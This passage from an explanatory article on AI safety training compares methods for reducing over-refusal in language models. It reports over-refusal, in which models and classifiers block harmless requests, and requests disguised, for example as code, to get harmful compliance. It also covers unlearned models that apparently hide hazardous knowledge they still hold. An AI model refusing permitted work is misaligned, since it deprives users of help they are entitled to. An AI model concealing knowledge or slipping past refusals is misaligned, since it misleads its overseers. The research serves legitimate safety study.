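where m is the level that both readings should reach. If m is 0.5, a request with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal reading. For a harmless request, any reading above zero adds to the penalty. Nothing in the formula multiplies or compares the two readings, so the link between them is indirect. In the layers that the researchers trained, though, the harmfulness and refusal directions did become more similar.

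The table compares HARC with some of the alternatives the researchers tested. Harmful compliance is the average across four kinds of disguise, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Harmful compliance | Refusals of safe *XSTest* prompts | Refusals of harmless CoCoNot prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 66.8 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 64.7 |
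| | Conditional steering | 35.5 | 28.3 | 26.2 | 55.9 |
| | Representation bending | 7.8 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 55.1 |
| | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 63.0 |
| | Conditional steering | 58.9 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 69.8 |
| | Representation bending | 1.9 | 100 | 100 | 46.2 |
| | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 71.7 |

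Representation bending, which changes activations more broadly, made Qwen refuse every harmless test prompt. HARC greatly reduced harmful compliance without this side effect, and refusals of *XSTest* prompts fell by about two-thirds in both models. Supervised fine-tuning used the same training prompts as HARC, so differences in data can't explain HARC's advantage over it. But HARC also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, which could account for part of that advantage.

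Adding preference training to HARC reduced harmful compliance in Llama to 1.5% but raised refusals of harmless CoCoNot prompts to 19.5%. In Qwen, it raised harmful compliance to 26.0%, about twice the rate with HARC alone.

HARC can strengthen only the signals that a model already has. Compliance with requests disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and by eight points in Qwen, because these requests barely activated either direction. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, HARC reduced compliance with code disguises from 68.8% to 24.2% and with the other three disguises to under 1%. Later training on harmful examples can undo HARC more easily than it can undo methods that change more of the model. The researchers did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked.

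### When is coupling better than separation?

Coupling can reduce over-refusal when the model's harm reading is correct but it refuses anyway, the pattern Zhao and colleagues found in wrongly refused requests. Suppose a harmless look-alike has a harm reading of 0.1 and a refusal reading of 0.7. If training makes the refusal reading follow the harm reading, the refusal reading falls to 0.1 and the model answers. This may be why HARC reduced refusals on *XSTest*. If the harm reading were mistakenly 0.7 as well, coupling would preserve the mistake. The developer would first have to separate harm from alarming wording, which the contrastive stage is meant to do.

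Whether to couple recognising harm with refusing also depends on the developer's policy. A general assistant should usually refuse when it recognises serious harm, so its developer has good reason to couple the two. A security firm, however, wants a model that recognises malicious software and analyses it anyway. HARC uses one harmfulness direction for every subject, so a model trained this way might be harder to adapt for the firm, which would need to separate cybersecurity from other kinds of harm and keep the others coupled to refusal. HARC's published tests don't measure this because they combine all subjects into one score.

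### Giving a concept its own place from the start

ACTOR, COCA and HARC all start with a model whose concepts are already arranged. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose where a concept will go before training begins. They argue that networks become harder to reorganise after early training, and that only a small share of a large model's concepts matter for safety. A developer could therefore reserve places for those few concepts and let training arrange the rest.

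They tested the idea on small networks that compressed colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructed them. The activations all had length 1, and one penalty discouraged them from crowding together. Another penalty,

1 − cosine similarity to (1, 0, 0, 0)

applied only to examples labelled "red". It is 0 when a red example lies exactly in the chosen direction and 1 when it is perpendicular. About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to put red in the intended place, even though the researchers deliberately made the labels unreliable.

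Projecting out the red direction raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime, purple, cyan and grey unchanged. If the network had replaced red with middle grey, the error would have been

[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25

so the network had lost nearly everything that distinguished red. This change was reversible. When the researchers instead deleted the weights connected to the red dimension, the error rose to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, because the network had also used that dimension for cyan. To prevent this, they trained another network with penalties that pushed all colours away from the red dimension early on, before the penalty for labelled examples moved red into it. Deleting the dimension then removed red and left cyan intact.

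Attracting a concept to a direction therefore doesn't reserve the direction for that concept, and even a reserved direction doesn't remove overlap in meaning. When the researchers projected out red, the damage to other colours was proportional to the square of their cosine similarity to red, so orange was damaged more than purple. If refusals followed the same rule, erasing either explosives or poisons would affect the other 41% as much as the erased concept, because their cosine similarity, given earlier, is 0.64 and 0.64² ≈ 0.41.

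The researchers chose the networks in these results from 60 training runs, partly because they were selective, although projecting out red was consistently selective across the runs. The larger uncertainty is whether anchoring works in language models. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the same research, lists the open problems. A transformer might bypass the reserved place by carrying a concept through its residual stream or through attention to earlier tokens. Abstract concepts may also need more labels than red did, and the penalties for many anchored concepts might conflict.

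Anthropic has tested a related approach, called GRAM, in language models. During training, GRAM directed what the model learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language into separate modules. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, without reducing general performance. This is much closer to practical use than the colour networks, but it separates knowledge of subjects rather than reasons for refusing. Deleting the cybersecurity module would also take the same abilities away from an attacker and from the security firm that needs them.

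### Has an unlearned model lost the knowledge?

A model that stops refusing dangerous requests is less of a risk if it can't answer them. After training, developers can try to make a model forget a dangerous subject by adjusting its weights, which is called unlearning. They usually check the result with questions about that subject, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer uses it to answer.

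Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Some models scored close to 25% on four-choice questions, the score expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

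In some of the models, unlearning seems to have created a hidden trigger, and text about cybersecurity now disrupts the model's calculations. This resembles a trained refusal more than forgetting, because it depends on recognising a subject. It could have similar side effects if harmless text sets off the disruption. The study shows that a low test score is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. It covers only one subject, and nine of the 23 models did not meet the "most questions" standard, so it can't establish that unlearning always fails.

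GRAM may avoid this problem because it controls where the knowledge goes as the model learns it. When Anthropic tried to restore deleted knowledge with a small amount of further training, a model trained with GRAM resisted about as well as one that had never seen the data. But the developer must choose the subjects before training, whereas unlearning can start from a finished model.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

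OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies a reply's safety grade by its helpfulness grade, so less depends on a single decision to refuse. For a dangerous request, for example, a bare refusal might score 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, a full answer 0, and a reply that gives safe background but leaves out the dangerous details 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

For a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, a full answer scores 1 × 1 = 1. A refusal scores 0.8 less, while a cautious partial reply would score only about 0.4 less. A model that is unsure whether a request is harmful can therefore give a safe partial answer and score reasonably well either way. This could make over-refusal less severe without the model learning to separate the two kinds of request internally.

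The method moves much of the difficulty to the grader. If the grader gives a low safety grade to a harmless answer about fireworks because it resembles advice about explosives, training will teach the model the same mistake.

### Keeping some safeguards outside the model

Anthropic still offers one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead of the more heavily safeguarded Fable. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the first version, reports that Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

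The classifiers are separate from the model, so adjusting the cybersecurity classifier can't weaken the model's own refusals about privacy. The access programme also checks who is asking, which the request itself may not show. This check might distinguish a defender from an attacker even when their questions are identical, which rearranging the model's concepts could not do.

Classifiers still make mistakes when subjects overlap. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) cites a comparison that Anthropic published for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of its cybersecurity safeguards. paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic states in the system card for that version that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable's cybersecurity abilities had increased, and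 that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. The classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

Over-refusal by the model itself seems to be a smaller problem. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports "very low rates of over-refusal" by Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Those rates describe the models' own responses, but classifiers can also block a Fable user's requests. If the model refused 0.5% of someone's harmless requests and a classifier blocked 2% of the others, about 2.5% would fail, and most of those failures would have nothing to do with how the model represents harm. The percentage that fail would probably be much higher for a security researcher than for someone asking about recipes.

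The same system card describes another way to correct a model's replies on one subject without retraining it. Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and some of its replies on child safety also needed improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by changing the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app. The change is easy to reverse, but it protects only the products that use those instructions. The model receives them with every request, so they could also affect its replies on other subjects.
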